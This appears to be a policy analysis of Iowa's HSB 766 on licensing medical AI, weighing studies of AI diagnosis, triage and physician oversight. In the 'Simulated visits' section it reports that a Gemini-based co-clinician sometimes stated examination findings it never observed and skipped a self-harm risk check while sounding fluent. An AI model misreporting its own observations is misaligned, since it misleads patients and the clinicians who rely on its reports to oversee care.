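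A simple majority would arguably have been enough, because the legislature would have ordered the board to adopt benchmarks and set their general level, that of a prudent human clinician. The barrier would then come from the statute, and the board would only fill in the detail. But the members' disagreements would mostly have been about the detail. For example, they might all have wanted the AI to control blood pressure as well as a clinician does, but disagreed about whether a company could show this with old patient records or had to run a trial, which could delay it by a year or more. If the trial requirement had passed with seven votes, a company would have had a plausible argument for asking a court to strike it down, so a careful board would have sought an eighth vote.

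Four members could therefore have held out for easier benchmarks. But they would have had some reason to compromise, because without benchmarks no company could have gotten an L3 license by the normal route or converted a provisional license to a full one.

An eleven-member board might also have struggled to write good benchmarks for every specialty. Bergman, a researcher interviewed by Penn LDI, a health policy institute at the University of Pennsylvania, wants a federal office to certify clinical competence and states to concentrate on matters such as supervision and enforcement. HSB 766 would have let the board recognize outside evaluation methods and told it to align with federal benchmarks where practicable. This would have reduced the board's work, but not the number of votes it had to take.

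The Cicero Institute settled the voting question in version 2.0 of the model act by adding "benchmark" and "licensing condition of general applicability" to the list of restrictions that need approval from two-thirds of the board. As a result, the board also cannot put the same condition on every license by an ordinary decision.

Version 2.0 also has the smaller, advisory board of the earlier ALEC draft. The licensing director could therefore grant an L3 license without the board's approval, but would need a two-thirds vote of the board before imposing general restrictions on AI providers. The institute also offers a version with no governing board, in which an existing state agency would run the scheme.

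### Authority over the other boards

Under HSB 766, only the new board could have regulated or disciplined AI providers. Iowa's medical board could not have required physicians to double-check the AI's prescriptions, and the state's pharmacy board could not have told pharmacists to refuse them. Both existing boards would have kept their power over a person's "independent professional conduct".

That line would have been hard to draw in practice. Suppose the AI prescribed a drug to which the patient was allergic, and a pharmacist dispensed it even though the pharmacy's own records showed the allergy. The pharmacy board might have tried to discipline the pharmacist for ignoring the records. The pharmacist could have replied that they were relying on a licensed AI provider, which no other board was allowed to penalize. The bill doesn't specify who would win.

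Penn LDI summarizes a proposal by Bressman and colleagues in which a new federal board would ideally oversee AI licensing. They suggest that the existing state medical boards could handle continuing oversight and discipline.

### Do professional boards protect their own?

The Cicero Institute justifies the two-thirds vote by arguing that professions use licensing to keep out competitors. In its summaries, it promises decisions based on safety data, "not professional turf wars". Slivinski (2025) makes the general argument in *The Case Against State Occupational Licensing Boards*, written for the Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank. Slivinski argues that states often leave enforcement of licensing laws to boards of industry insiders, who have a financial incentive to shut out rivals.

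There is good evidence that this happens. In North Carolina, a state board made up mostly of practicing dentists told nondentists to stop selling teeth whitening, and in 2015 the US Supreme Court ruled that the board was not automatically immune from antitrust law. The Mercatus Center, a free-market research center, points out that osteopathic physicians went without hospital privileges for years and won them only after many lawsuits and their service in Vietnam. In an interview with the radio program Marketplace, law professor Rebecca Allensworth recalls a programmer who lost his start-up after a board decided he needed a license to install alarm systems. She also says licensing boards resisted telemedicine.

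Most of these cases involve trained people or low-risk businesses. A board could check osteopaths' medical training, whereas an AI company would still have to show that its product was safe. A profession's financial interest is a good reason to examine its safety claims closely, but those claims may still be true.

A dispute in Utah shows how hard it can be to tell the two motives apart. In April 2026, the state's medical licensing board recommended suspending a pilot in which AI helps to renew prescriptions. According to Penn LDI, the board had learned of the pilot only after it began. Renewals can also bring paying patients into physicians' offices, so a skeptic might suspect the board of protecting its authority or physicians' income. But the board also gave a clinical reason, that a renewal requires a fresh assessment of the patient. Tanner reports a similar concern from Brian Anderson,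 head of the Coalition for Health AI, who said that a patient's laboratory results might call for a change in the medication.

The requirement for written findings would have handled a dispute like this fairly well. A board that has to identify a risk, support it with evidence and choose the mildest remedy can't easily present a rule that shields a profession from competition as a safety rule. The two-thirds vote is harder to justify, because the bill already made clinicians a minority of the board. The four clinicians could have passed a rule by themselves only at a meeting with no more than seven members present. Requiring six votes out of eleven would have prevented that without giving any four members a veto.

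AI companies could also have gained too much influence over the board. The bill didn't stop at-large members from working for AI companies or investing in them, although Iowa's general ethics laws would have applied. Nonalgorithmic argues that the model act's two-thirds rule, damages cap and insurance mandates plainly serve those companies' economic interests.

Telemedicine partly supports Tibben's point, in Iowa Public Radio's report, that the existing boards' rules evolve with medicine. Telemedicine is now a normal part of care, but it became widely used only when the pandemic forced the change. The argument is strongest for AI that a licensed human supervises, because the medical board can adjust what it expects of that human. It doesn't work for L3, where no licensed human makes decisions about the patient, and a board that licenses people can't create a license for a company without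 new legislation.

### The case against any license

Some opponents thought the scheme regulated too much. Miller (2026), in *House Bill 945*, gave Idaho's version a score of −6 for the Idaho Freedom Foundation, a group that favors smaller government. The bill lost one point each for creating a board, giving it regulatory powers, raising barriers to the market, charging fees, allowing state spending and imposing penalties. Miller's list of barriers includes the bond, insurance, background checks and medical director, all of which Iowa's bill also required.

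The scoring method counts each of these as a burden and gives no credit for what a license would allow. An AI that prescribes by itself has no clear legal way to operate in Iowa today, so the L3 license would have opened a market for it. The objection is stronger for advisory AI. A company can now offer, without a state license, a chatbot that discusses a user's chest pain. Under HSB 766, it might have needed an L1 license, insurance, a bond and annual reports to keep offering it.

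## Whether AI is as safe as a prudent clinician

To start at L3, an AI provider would have had to perform at least as well as "a reasonably prudent human health care provider" in the same or a similar specialty. By late 2026, AI systems had beaten physicians at diagnosing written cases in many studies. Questioning real patients and acting safely on their answers is harder, and success at these tasks doesn't prove that patients end up healthier. The evidence for AI working alone is most complete for screening people with diabetes for eye disease, which is a narrow task.

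### The human standard

"Reasonably prudent" comes from malpractice law, where it helps courts judge what a clinician did for one patient. The Iowa Legislature's text doesn't convert it into an error rate, so the board would have had to choose one with little guidance. At a conference covered by Tanner, Brian Anderson of the Coalition for Health AI asked whether software that detects sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection, would be good enough at 95 percent accuracy, or 80, or 70. "We don't know the answer to these questions," Anderson said.

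The board would also have had to decide which clinicians to compare the AI with. "Health care provider" covers nurse practitioners as well as physicians, so a company whose AI adjusts blood-pressure medicine might ask for a comparison with a nurse practitioner, while a skeptic might want a cardiologist. Most clinicians who perform below the median aren't negligent, so a company could also argue that a prudent clinician is someone a little worse than average. The fairest approach would be to give the AI and a group of ordinary clinicians the same patients and count the same kinds of mistakes.

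### What the board could have measured

The bill listed five kinds of evidence that the benchmarks "may include", so the board could have left out any of them. One was "clinically validated testing", which the bill didn't define. The other four were false positive and false negative rates, results for subgroups of patients, calibration, and real-world outcomes.

Suppose an AI advises 1,000 people with chest pain, 20 of whom are having a heart attack. It tells 2 of those 20 to stay home, a false negative rate of 10 percent. It also sends 98 of the other 980 to the emergency room, a false positive rate of 10 percent. Of the 116 people it sends, only 18 are having a heart attack. The company could eliminate false negatives by sending all 1,000, so neither rate means much without the other.

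Subgroup results show which patients are more likely to get bad advice. If the AI gives good advice to 95 percent of 900 younger patients and 60 percent of 100 patients over 75, its overall score is 91.5 percent. A clinician who gives good advice to 90 percent of each group has a lower overall score but is much safer for the older patients.

Calibration is how closely an AI's risk estimates match what happens. If it estimates a 2 percent risk of a heart attack for each of 200 people, about 4 should be having one. If 12 are, the true risk is 6 percent, and people who stayed home because of the estimate relied on a figure that was too low. The AI may still have correctly ranked these people below sicker ones, so a test of ranking alone would miss the problem. In *Auto-MD-bench*, a study of AI agents that build medical prediction models, Zhou, Zou and colleagues (2026) concluded that a model's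 score on its main task was not enough to judge it for medical use.

Real-world outcomes are what happens to patients after they receive care. If an AI manages blood pressure for 1,000 people and 12 have a stroke within two years, compared with 10 of 1,000 similar people treated by clinicians, the stroke rate is 20 percent higher among the AI's patients. But a difference of two strokes could easily be due to chance, so a useful comparison would need many more patients.

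An AI can also make fewer errors than clinicians overall but more of the rare, grave ones. Suppose that for every 10,000 patients, clinicians make 800 minor errors and 5 grave ones, while an AI makes 400 minor errors and 20 grave ones. The AI makes 420 errors in total, compared with 805 for clinicians, but its patients are four times as likely to suffer a grave error. The bill required "clinical competency, accuracy, and safety outcomes" to reach the human level, so a company should not have been able to make up for worse safety with better accuracy.

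Rare errors are hard to count, however. As a rule of thumb, if a test finds no grave errors, the true rate could still be as high as 3 divided by the number of patients. An AI that made no grave errors in 100 patients could therefore still make 3 in every 100. To show that its AI was no worse than the clinicians in this example, a company would need to test it on about 6,000 patients without a grave error.

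Exam scores are a poor substitute for a safety test. *Toward a test of medical AI superintelligence*, a 2026 comment in *Nature Medicine*, describes NOHARM, a 2025 benchmark that tested 31 language models on 100 real cases that primary care clinicians had referred to specialists for advice. The models' recommendations could have caused severe harm in up to 22.2 percent of cases. That rate is out of date because developers have since released better models. But the models' safety correlated only moderately with their scores on tests of medical knowledge, which is a good reason to test newer models' safety directly too.

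### Written cases

The same comment lists eight studies from 2024 to 2026 in which AI outscored physicians. Several tested AMIE, Google's system for diagnostic conversations, and one tested MIRA, a German system that works through hospital records. *Performance of Clinical AI System and Physicians and Frontier Language Models* (2026) also reports a September comparison on 150 primary care cases. The table gives some of the results.

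| Task | AI | Physicians' score | AI's score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Deciding how to manage written cases | OpenAI o1 | 34% | 89% |
| Giving a second opinion on 76 real emergency cases, from text | OpenAI o1 | 55% | 67% |
| Diagnosing 311 emergency cases from old hospital records | MIRA (GPT-4o and o1-preview) | 78% | 88% |
| Planning appropriate care at a first visit, with patient actors | AMIE (Gemini 1.5 Flash) | 72% | 95% |
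| Naming the main diagnosis in 150 primary care cases | Doctorina | 57% | 82% |

Physicians had some disadvantages in these studies. Most of the cases supplied the relevant facts, though gathering them is much of a physician's normal work. The physicians compared with AMIE had to message the actors in an unfamiliar chat window. In MIRA's simulated hospital, the patients' answers came from discharge summaries, which clinicians write after the diagnosis is known.

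The AI had a disadvantage too. According to The Decoder, AMIE and MIRA ran on base models that were already outdated when the studies appeared. The more current September study tested Doctorina, a specialized clinical system, and general models from four families. Kimi named the main diagnosis in 78.7 percent of cases, Opus in 74.0, GPT in 70.7 and Gemini in 66.7. Reviewers judged these models separately from the physicians, so the comparison is less direct, but all four scored well above the physicians' 57 percent. Doctorina's lead over Kimi was small enough to be due to chance.

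Some AI systems can therefore diagnose common adult illnesses from a written description at least as well as physicians, and this no longer requires a specialized system. The evidence is weaker for treatment, because there are fewer studies and it is harder to agree on the right answer. According to Nature Asia, AMIE's developers say it needs more work before it is ready for clinical care.

### Simulated visits

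An AI does less well when it has to find the facts itself. *Towards Conversational Medical AI with Eyes, Ears and a Voice* (Shah, Gusdorf and colleagues, 2026) tested Google's AI co-clinician, a Gemini-based system that can see and hear a patient over video. Ten resident physicians acted out 20 scenarios in 120 visits, which the researchers divided equally among the co-clinician, a simpler version of it, OpenAI's GPT-Realtime and three primary care physicians. The residents then scored each visit against a checklist for that case.

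| Skill | Physicians | AI co-clinician |
|---|---|---|
| Deciding how urgently the patient needs care | 92% | 92% |
| Detecting danger signs | 87% | 67% |
| Choosing treatment steps | 88% | 69% |
| Examining the patient by video | 73% | 51% |

The co-clinician came closer to the physicians on general ratings of the same visits. For the quality of its plan, for example, it scored 82 percent, against 90 percent for the physicians. It was fluent and professional even when it left out important questions. In the depression case, it didn't properly check for a risk of self-harm. It sometimes reported examination findings it had never observed, apparently because they fit the diagnosis it expected. A board that relied on general ratings might have thought the system was nearly ready for L3 and missed the serious safety gap that the checklists revealed.

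The study was small, and the actors knew when they were talking to a physician, which may have affected their scores. The visits took place between October 2025 and February 2026, and Google has released newer Gemini models since then. The exact gaps the study found are therefore out of date, but a company seeking an L3 license for video visits would need to show that it had closed them.

### Recognizing an emergency

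For an AI that sees patients first, the most dangerous error is to send home someone who needs an emergency room. In February 2026, researchers at Mount Sinai, a New York health system, published a safety evaluation of ChatGPT Health, OpenAI's health chatbot. Mount Sinai's *Research Identifies Blind Spots in AI Medical Triage* calls it the first independent evaluation of the chatbot's safety. The researchers gave the chatbot 60 written cases, with 16 variations of each, and compared its advice with the judgments of three physicians. It recommended too little urgency in 52 percent of emergencies and too much in 65 percent of nonurgent cases, according to the American Academy of Family Physicians' *Artificial Intelligence Health Tools for the General Public Fall Short*.

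The 52 percent figure comes from only four cases, which involved severe asthma attacks or diabetic ketoacidosis, a dangerous complication of diabetes. In *Evaluation format, not only model capability, shapes measured triage failure*, Fraile Navarro, Sheng and colleagues (2026) traced it to 33 errors in 64 responses to those cases. They then gave the original 60 cases to six newer models, including GPT-5.4, Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro. These models recommended too little urgency in 17 percent of their responses to the four emergencies.

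The answer format made a large difference to the results. In the original test, the chatbot had to choose one of four lettered options, from staying home to going to the emergency room, and couldn't ask questions. When the newer models could answer the same four cases in their own words, the error rate rose to 50 percent. All of these errors were advice to get care the same day, which the scoring counted as "within 24 to 48 hours". In a separate test on another asthma case, the format had the opposite effect. Gemini 3.1 Pro never chose the emergency option in 25 attempts, but it recommended emergency care all 25 times when it could write freely.

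So the original figure is a poor estimate of how often current AI misses emergencies. The problem may not be solved, though, since same-day care may be too slow for a severe asthma attack. Fraile Navarro and colleagues also didn't test ChatGPT Health, which wasn't available in their region. OpenAI says that ChatGPT Health "isn't intended for diagnosis or treatment" (Healthcare Brew, 2026), so it would not have been a candidate for L3. A board should test the product in the form that patients will use, including its follow-up questions.

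The retest also shows how hard it would be to define the human standard. A physician reviewed 15 of the most disputed answers without seeing how anyone else had scored them. For only 6 of the 15, the physician chose a level of urgency within the range that the original study counted as correct. This was only one physician reviewing unusually difficult answers, but it shows that prudent clinicians don't always agree.

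Some chatbots make the opposite error and treat too many patients as emergencies. In *Single-turn emergency psychiatric triage across 15 frontier AI chatbots* (2026), GPT-5 recognized all 28 emergencies but chose the right level of urgency in only 45.5 percent of its 112 responses, mostly because it treated less urgent cases as more urgent than they were. A service like that would miss few crises but would send many people to emergency rooms needlessly. With only 28 emergencies tested, though, the true miss rate could be as high as 12 percent. OpenAI has since replaced GPT-5, and the study also tested the newer GPT-5.4.

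### Real people

Patients leave things out, misunderstand questions and ignore advice. *Reliability of LLMs as medical assistants for the general public* (Bean, Payne and colleagues, February 2026) measured how much this matters in a randomized study of 1,298 people in Britain. It asked them to imagine themselves in one of ten medical situations, name the likely conditions and decide where to go for help. Some used GPT-4o, Llama 3 or Command R+, and the rest used whatever they normally would, mostly an internet search.

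When the researchers gave the full scenario directly to the models, the models named a relevant condition 94.9 percent of the time. People using the same models did so less than 34.5 percent of the time, which was worse than people without the models, and they were no better at choosing where to go for care. In 16 of the 30 conversations that the researchers read closely, the person's first message left out important information. Two people described a brain hemorrhage in very similar words, and the chatbot told one to seek emergency care and the other to lie down in a dark room.

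The participants weren't ill, and all three models are long out of date, so the percentages are weak evidence about current AI. The AI that Bean and colleagues tested was also advisory. At L3, a correct diagnosis would not go unused because the patient overlooked it, but the AI would still depend on what the patient told it.

Better interviewing can fix part of that problem. *SymptomAI* (Breda, Yousif and colleagues, 2026) randomly assigned 13,917 Fitbit app users to describe their own symptoms to one of five versions of a Gemini-based chatbot between June 2025 and April 2026. One version, running on Gemini 2.0 Flash, let the user lead the conversation, while the other four questioned the user before listing possible diagnoses. Those four were about 28 percent more accurate on average than the user-led version.

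The researchers also compared the AI with physicians on 517 cases in which the user later reported a clinician's diagnosis. Physicians read the same conversations and wrote their own lists of possible diagnoses. Other physicians, who didn't know who had written each list, found the correct diagnosis in the AI's top five significantly more often than in the physicians'. But the physicians who wrote the lists could not ask their own questions or examine anyone, so this is stronger evidence about interpreting an interview than about conducting one. Only 9 percent of the users reported a diagnosis, and the researchers could not verify those reports.

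Brodeur, Koshy and colleagues (2026) also tried AMIE in a working clinic. In *A prospective clinical feasibility study of a conversational diagnostic AI*, 100 adults chatted with it up to five days before an urgent care appointment at a Boston academic medical center. A physician watched every conversation live and could stop it if the patient seemed to be at risk. The physicians never had to stop one, but they stepped in with a comment three times, once to make sure a patient didn't have an emergency.

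AMIE's list of possible diagnoses included the final diagnosis in 90 percent of the 98 cases analyzed and ranked it first in 56 percent. Physicians who reviewed treatment plans without knowing their source found no significant difference in safety between AMIE's plans and those of the clinicians who saw the patients. They rated the clinicians' plans as more practical and cost-effective.

These results are encouraging, but several features of the study made AMIE's job easier or its results harder to interpret:

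- Clinic staff had already ruled out patients who needed emergency care, and the study excluded pregnant patients and mental health complaints.
- The patients were younger than the clinic's usual urgent care patients.
- The clinicians received AMIE's conversation and list of diagnoses before the visit, so their own conclusions weren't independent of it.
- In 52 of the 98 cases, no diagnostic test confirmed the final diagnosis.
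- Patients never saw AMIE's treatment plans, so nobody learned what would have happened if they had followed them.

By the rule of thumb for rare events, 100 conversations without a safety stop are compatible with a true rate of safety stops as high as about 3 percent. Two other patients had started chatting before it became clear that they wanted to discuss a pregnancy or mental health concern, which the study excluded, rather than the reason on their chart. An L3 company would have faced the same difficulty keeping its AI within its approved use. Partway through, the researchers switched from Gemini 2.5 Pro to the faster Gemini 2.5 Flash because the system had become slow. They expected little loss of quality, but a licensed company that made such a switch should have to show that the loss was small.

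Doctronic, the company in Utah's prescription pilot, has published a larger comparison. *Toward the Autonomous AI Doctor* (Hayat, Kudrautsau and colleagues, 2025) covers 500 consecutive urgent care telehealth visits from March 2025. Doctronic's AI, a system of more than 100 agents built on language models, interviewed each patient before a clinician saw them by video. The AI and the clinician chose the same main diagnosis in 81 percent of cases and had compatible treatment plans in 99.2 percent.

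The high level of agreement is weaker evidence than it looks. The clinicians had the AI's notes before they met the patient, so some of them may have accepted its diagnosis. Another AI model, from OpenAI's GPT-4 generation, judged whether the diagnoses and plans matched. A physician reviewed the 97 cases where the model found different main diagnoses and preferred the AI's notes in 35 and the clinician's in 9. In the rest, the two diagnoses were actually the same or the physician couldn't tell which was better. The physician could easily tell which notes came from the AI. Most of the researchers also work for Doctronic. Agreement can't show that either side was right, and to find that out, Doctronic would have needed to follow the patients and see how they did.

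No AI in these studies treated a real patient without a clinician. The studies are good evidence that AI can interview adults with ordinary complaints and produce a useful list of diagnoses while a clinician remains responsible. L3 would also have let the AI act on that list, and for most complaints the studies don't show that AI can do so as safely as a prudent clinician.

### What one narrow task required

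Diabetic retinopathy is damage to blood vessels in the eye that can cause blindness if not caught in time. In April 2018 the FDA authorized IDx-DR, the first device to screen for it without a clinician interpreting the images. Staff at a primary care clinic photograph the patient's eyes, and the software outputs a recommendation either to see an eye specialist or to be screened again in a year. Under HSB 766, IDx-DR would probably have counted as fully autonomous AI.

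*Pivotal trial of an autonomous AI-based diagnostic system* (Abràmoff et al., 2018) describes the company's prospective test of IDx-DR. The trial enrolled 900 adults with diabetes and no known retinopathy at 10 primary care sites. Staff with no experience in eye photography took the pictures, as they would in normal use. Experts at a separate reading center then graded more detailed images of the same eyes.

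Of the 819 patients with complete results, 198 had disease serious enough to refer. The software detected 173 of them, or 87 percent, and missed 25. It correctly cleared 556 of the other 621, or 90 percent. The company had set targets in advance of more than 85 percent for detecting disease and more than 82.5 percent for clearing patients without it, so it couldn't choose targets to fit the results.

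This trial is much closer to what an L3 benchmark should be than any of the chatbot studies. The researchers tested the finished product on its intended users, in the settings where they would use it, and reported both false positives and false negatives against an independent standard. But they didn't compare the software with ordinary clinicians, so even this trial would not have directly answered the bill's question of whether AI is as safe as a prudent human. The FDA has since cleared similar systems from other companies, beginning with EyeArt in 2020.

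The task was also unusually easy to test because it involves one disease, one kind of image and two possible answers. Experts can check the answer against better images, and a false positive usually leads only to a specialist visit. A chatbot that treats any complaint must consider hundreds of possible diagnoses, and it can do harm with a prescription as well as by missing a disease. Approval for eye screening is a good precedent for autonomous AI in general, but it gives a board little evidence about whether a particular chatbot is safe.

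### Whether patients end up healthier

An accurate AI may not improve anyone's health if its patients would have received the same care anyway or don't follow its advice. A less accurate one could still help patients who would otherwise have received no care. Measuring the effect on health requires following the AI's patients and comparing them with similar people who received normal care.

There is some evidence of this kind for eye screening. In a randomized trial of 164 young people with diabetes, published in 2024, Wolf and colleagues offered half an IDx-DR exam at their diabetes clinic and referred the other half to an eye specialist. All of the first group had an eye exam within six months, compared with 22 percent of the second. The trial didn't measure eyesight, but treating retinopathy is known to prevent blindness, so it is reasonable to expect that finding more cases early would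 save some people's sight.

The chatbot studies didn't measure health. The review *Agentic AI in medicine* (2026) warns that simulated tests can't replace testing in real care. It recommends trials at independent institutions, comparisons with current practice, and "silent deployment", in which an AI runs alongside real care but nobody acts on its output. Silent deployment would suit an L3 applicant because it can reveal dangerous recommendations before any patient receives them.

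A company that wanted its AI to renew and adjust blood-pressure medicine could collect the rest of the evidence fairly easily. After a silent trial, it could randomly assign a few thousand patients to the AI, supervised by a physician at L2, or to their usual clinician. Patients can measure their blood pressure cheaply at home, and it responds to treatment within weeks, so the company would soon know whether the AI controlled it as well as the clinicians did. It could also count falls, kidney injuries and emergency visits in both groups.

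## Whether a human must check each decision

The main objection to HSB 766 was that L3 would have let AI treat patients without a clinician checking its decisions. Studies from 2025 and 2026 suggest that clinicians catch some of an AI's errors but miss many others. Clinicians can also add errors when the AI is better at the task than they are. A check is more useful if the clinician has time to do it properly and must approve a decision before it takes effect.

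Dennis Tibben of the Iowa Independent Physician Group told the subcommittee that "an individual human that has a training in health care" should serve as a safety check, especially while the models are so new (Iowa Public Radio). John Whyte, the AMA's chief executive, took a similar position in Axios' *Doctors argue their role in the age of AI* (2026), saying that for now physicians "have to be in the loop". For such a check to make patients safer, three things have to be true:

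- The reviewer notices errors that the AI makes.
- The reviewer rarely replaces a right decision with a wrong one.
- The reviewer has enough time and information to judge the case.

### What the bill required

A "safety check" could mean that a clinician must approve every decision before it takes effect, or only that a clinician can stop one. It could also mean that someone reads a sample of the records afterward, or that the AI handles most cases alone and passes the hard ones to a human.

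| Check | L2 (supervised) | L3 (fully autonomous) |
|---|---|---|
| Approval before action | Only if the board required it | Only if the board required it |
| Power to intervene | Required | Not required |
| Review of a sample afterward | No set number of cases; the medical director oversees quality and the board arranges safety audits | Same as L2 |
| Escalation of hard cases | The medical director oversees the rules, but the bill doesn't say which cases to escalate | Same as L2 |

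An L2 supervisor didn't have to look at a prescription before the patient picked it up, so anyone who wants a human to check every decision should object to L2 as well as L3.

The board could have come close to what Tibben wanted by requiring a physician to confirm a set number of diagnoses or treatments before the company reduced its supervision. That would fit a concern about models that are "brand new". But the board did not have to impose this requirement, and the "right to try" clause would have lifted it for many patients.

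### Whether reviewers catch the AI's errors

In *Large language models improve physician accuracy but lead to false reliance*, Chanda, Wies and colleagues (2026) gave 46 dermatology physicians 16 test questions each. The physicians answered alone, then saw an answer from CORA, an AI system that cites its sources, and could change their own. Their accuracy rose from 70.8 to 82.6 percent.

That result shows that AI can help physicians. To find out how well the physicians checked the AI, one can work back from the published counts, which give this breakdown of all 736 decisions:

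| | CORA was right | CORA was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Physician's final answer was right | 577 | 31 |
| Physician's final answer was wrong | 67 | 61 |

CORA made 92 errors, and the physicians avoided 31 of them, or about a third. In 44 of the other 61 cases, the physician's own first answer had also been wrong, so the physician had little chance of spotting CORA's error. In the remaining 17, the physician started with the right answer and gave it up.

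CORA's citations contributed heavily to this. Physicians abandoned their own right answer in 15 of 23 cases when they thought a source supported CORA's wrong one, but in only 2 of 25 when they saw no such support. Accepting a machine's wrong suggestion is known as automation bias, and showing the AI's reasons doesn't reliably prevent it. *AI Consilium* (2026) describes an older experiment by Jabbour and colleagues in which biased AI advice made clinicians less accurate, even when the AI gave visual explanations.

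CORA ran on Llama 4 Scout, which is well behind current models. A better model would make fewer errors, but the remaining errors might be harder to spot, and a reviewer who rarely finds a mistake has less reason to keep looking.

### Whether reviewers add errors

The same table shows 67 cases where CORA was right and the physician's final answer was wrong. The physicians therefore added about twice as many errors as they removed. CORA alone would have scored 87.5 percent, about five points more than the physicians who used it.

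Other trials have found a similar order. Goh, Gallo and colleagues tested 50 physicians on written cases in late 2023 and found that access to GPT-4 barely changed their scores (*Large Language Model Influence on Diagnostic Reasoning*, 2024). Everett, Bunning and colleagues used the same kind of cases with 70 clinicians and a version of GPT-4 set up to compare its reasoning with theirs (*From tool to teammate in a randomized controlled trial*, 2026).

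| Study | Clinicians alone | Clinicians with AI | AI alone |
|---|---|---|---|
| Goh and colleagues (medians) | 74% | 76% | 92% |
| Everett and colleagues, AI answers first | 75% | 85% | 87% |
| Everett and colleagues, clinician answers first | 75% | 82% | 87% |
| Chanda and colleagues | 71% | 83% | 88% |

The better-designed system in the Everett trial closed most of the gap between clinicians using AI and AI alone, and the remaining difference could be due to chance. Among clinicians who answered first, seeing the AI's analysis raised scores for the diagnosis and next steps in 36 percent of cases but lowered them in 8 percent.

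The most recent of these trials, which used GPT-5.4, appears in the updated version of *First, do NOHARM* (Wu, Nateghi Haredasht and colleagues, 2025). In this randomized study, 101 physicians wrote management plans for cases from the NOHARM benchmark. They did better with AI than without it but worse than the leading models alone. Those who used the AI exchanged fewer than two rounds of messages with it on average and often left its good recommendations out of their plans.

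This trial also provides the best evidence for keeping a human involved. If the physicians had added all of the AI's recommendations to their own plans, the combined plans would have scored higher than either the physicians' or the AI's alone, so the physicians must have contributed something that the AI missed.

In an August 2026 JAMA essay, *Will Autonomous AI Exceed AI-Aided Physicians as the Best Medical Care?*, Ezekiel Emanuel, Vinod Khosla and two co-authors argue that once AI is consistently better than physicians at a task, having physicians correct it will probably make care worse. They rely partly on an analysis of 106 experiments in many fields, according to epocrates' *Will AI alone best physician-AI collaboration?* (2026). In those experiments, combining humans with AI improved results when the human was better than the AI and worsened them when the AI was better. One of the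 four authors runs an AI clinic company and another has invested in it, so both stand to gain if legislators accept the argument.

The essay's logic is sound for a task on which AI really is better, but applying it to HSB 766 requires care. Most of the evidence comes from written cases, and a physician who can talk to the patient may learn something the AI never asked about.

The studies also let a clinician who had their own answer make the final decision. In 61 of the 67 cases where CORA was right and the dermatologists were wrong, the dermatologists had kept their first answer. An L2 supervisor might never form their own answer, because the AI's decision would take effect unless they stopped it. Such a supervisor would probably introduce fewer errors than the dermatologists did, but would also catch fewer of the AI's errors.

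Finally, average scores can hide the rare, grave errors that a safety check is mainly meant to prevent. A physician who wrongly changed ten harmless prescriptions but stopped one fatal one would score poorly on most of these tests and still be worth having. None of these trials was large enough to show how often physicians catch such errors.

### Results from working clinics

The largest studies in real clinics come from Kenya, where AI checked the clinicians' work. OpenAI and Penda Health, which runs primary care clinics in and around Nairobi, studied a tool called AI Consult that reads the clinician's notes during a visit and warns of possible mistakes. *AI-based Clinical Decision Support* (2025) covers 39,849 visits at 15 clinics. Clinicians with the tool made 16 percent fewer diagnostic errors and 13 percent fewer treatment errors than those without it.

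Agweyu, Mwaniki and colleagues (2026) then tested whether patients did better with the tool. In *Generative AI-enabled clinical decision support system in primary care*, they randomly assigned 103 Penda clinicians to work with or without it and analyzed 9,347 patients. Treatment failed within 14 days for 2.2 percent of patients in the AI group and 2.0 percent in the other group. After adjustment for differences between clinicians and clinics, the odds of failure were 23 percent lower with AI, but this difference could easily be due to chance. The clinicians with AI did write better notes and treatment plans.

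*Insights from Sumant Ranji, MD*, a reply to the JAMA essay, cites this trial as a warning that better decisions on paper may not mean healthier patients. The warning is fair, but the trial can't rule out a useful benefit. Most primary care patients recover anyway, and the University of Birmingham's *AI clinical support tool improved clinician decisions in real-world primary care trial* says that detecting a modest effect on deaths or hospital stays could take more than 100,000 patients.

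The trial also showed how busy clinicians respond to warnings. Experts reviewed 1,000 of the tool's most serious alerts and judged 918 of them mostly or definitely safe and appropriate. The clinicians followed the advice fully in 195 cases, partly in 573 and not at all in 232. The experts thought the clinician's response was unjustified in 716 cases. Most of these clinicians had a three-year diploma and worked without a senior colleague to consult, so an Iowa physician might do better. But a company could not assume that its L2 supervisor would act on an alert.

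### Eighteen seconds

A physician with an hour to approve 200 AI decisions about blood-pressure medicine would have 18 seconds for each. The clinicians in the Everett trial took more than ten minutes per case, and at that speed 200 cases would take about 35 hours. Their cases were diagnostic puzzles, and a routine renewal should be much quicker. But even at one minute each, the physician would need 3 hours and 20 minutes.

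In 18 seconds, a physician can read the drug, the dose and the latest blood-pressure reading, but probably can't also look through the lab results and the patient's conversation with the AI. More time would allow that, but the physician still might not learn about dizziness or a new pregnancy if the AI never asked, because the record wouldn't mention it.

Now suppose that 4 of the 200 decisions are wrong. The physician could spend the hour in one of three ways:

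- **Approve all 200.** A reviewer who caught a third of the errors, as the dermatologists did with no such time limit, would stop one or two of the four. At 18 seconds each, the physician might well stop none.
- **Read 20 at random afterward, for three minutes each.** On average, the sample would include fewer than one of the four errors, and the patient might already have taken the drug. After 30 such days, though, the physician would have read 600 records containing about 12 errors, which could be enough to reveal a fault and fix it for later patients.
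- **Read the 20 that the AI is least sure about, before it acts.** If those 20 include three of the four errors, the physician has three minutes to find each one. If the AI is confident and wrong, they include none.

Escalating only the hard cases makes the best use of a physician's time, but only if the AI can identify them. Wu and colleagues write that models can't yet do this reliably. They also think checking every case is unsustainable as AI produces more recommendations, and they expect clinicians to move toward auditing.

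A second AI might do some of the checking. When Wu and colleagues had one model review another's advice, the potential for harm fell if the final reviewer was a strong model. Teams of models from different companies also did better than one company's model reviewing itself. AI review wouldn't satisfy Tibben, but it could screen all 200 decisions and give the physician a better list of 20 to check.

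HSB 766 set no limit on how many patients an L2 supervisor could cover. The board could have set one in its rules for supervision agreements, though a company might have argued that a strict limit restricted its practice and so needed eight votes.

### Whether supervisors would lose their skills

A physician who mostly watches an AI may get worse at the work they are supposed to check. The best-known evidence comes from colonoscopy, in which a doctor uses a camera to look for bowel growths that could become cancer. Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues (2025) studied 19 experienced doctors at four Polish centers that had introduced AI to help spot these growths. They looked only at colonoscopies done without the AI, 1,443 in all. The doctors found growths in 28.4 percent of patients before the centers adopted AI and 22.4 percent afterward, according to The Decoder's *Doctors detected fewer lesions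 after routinely using AI during colonoscopies*.

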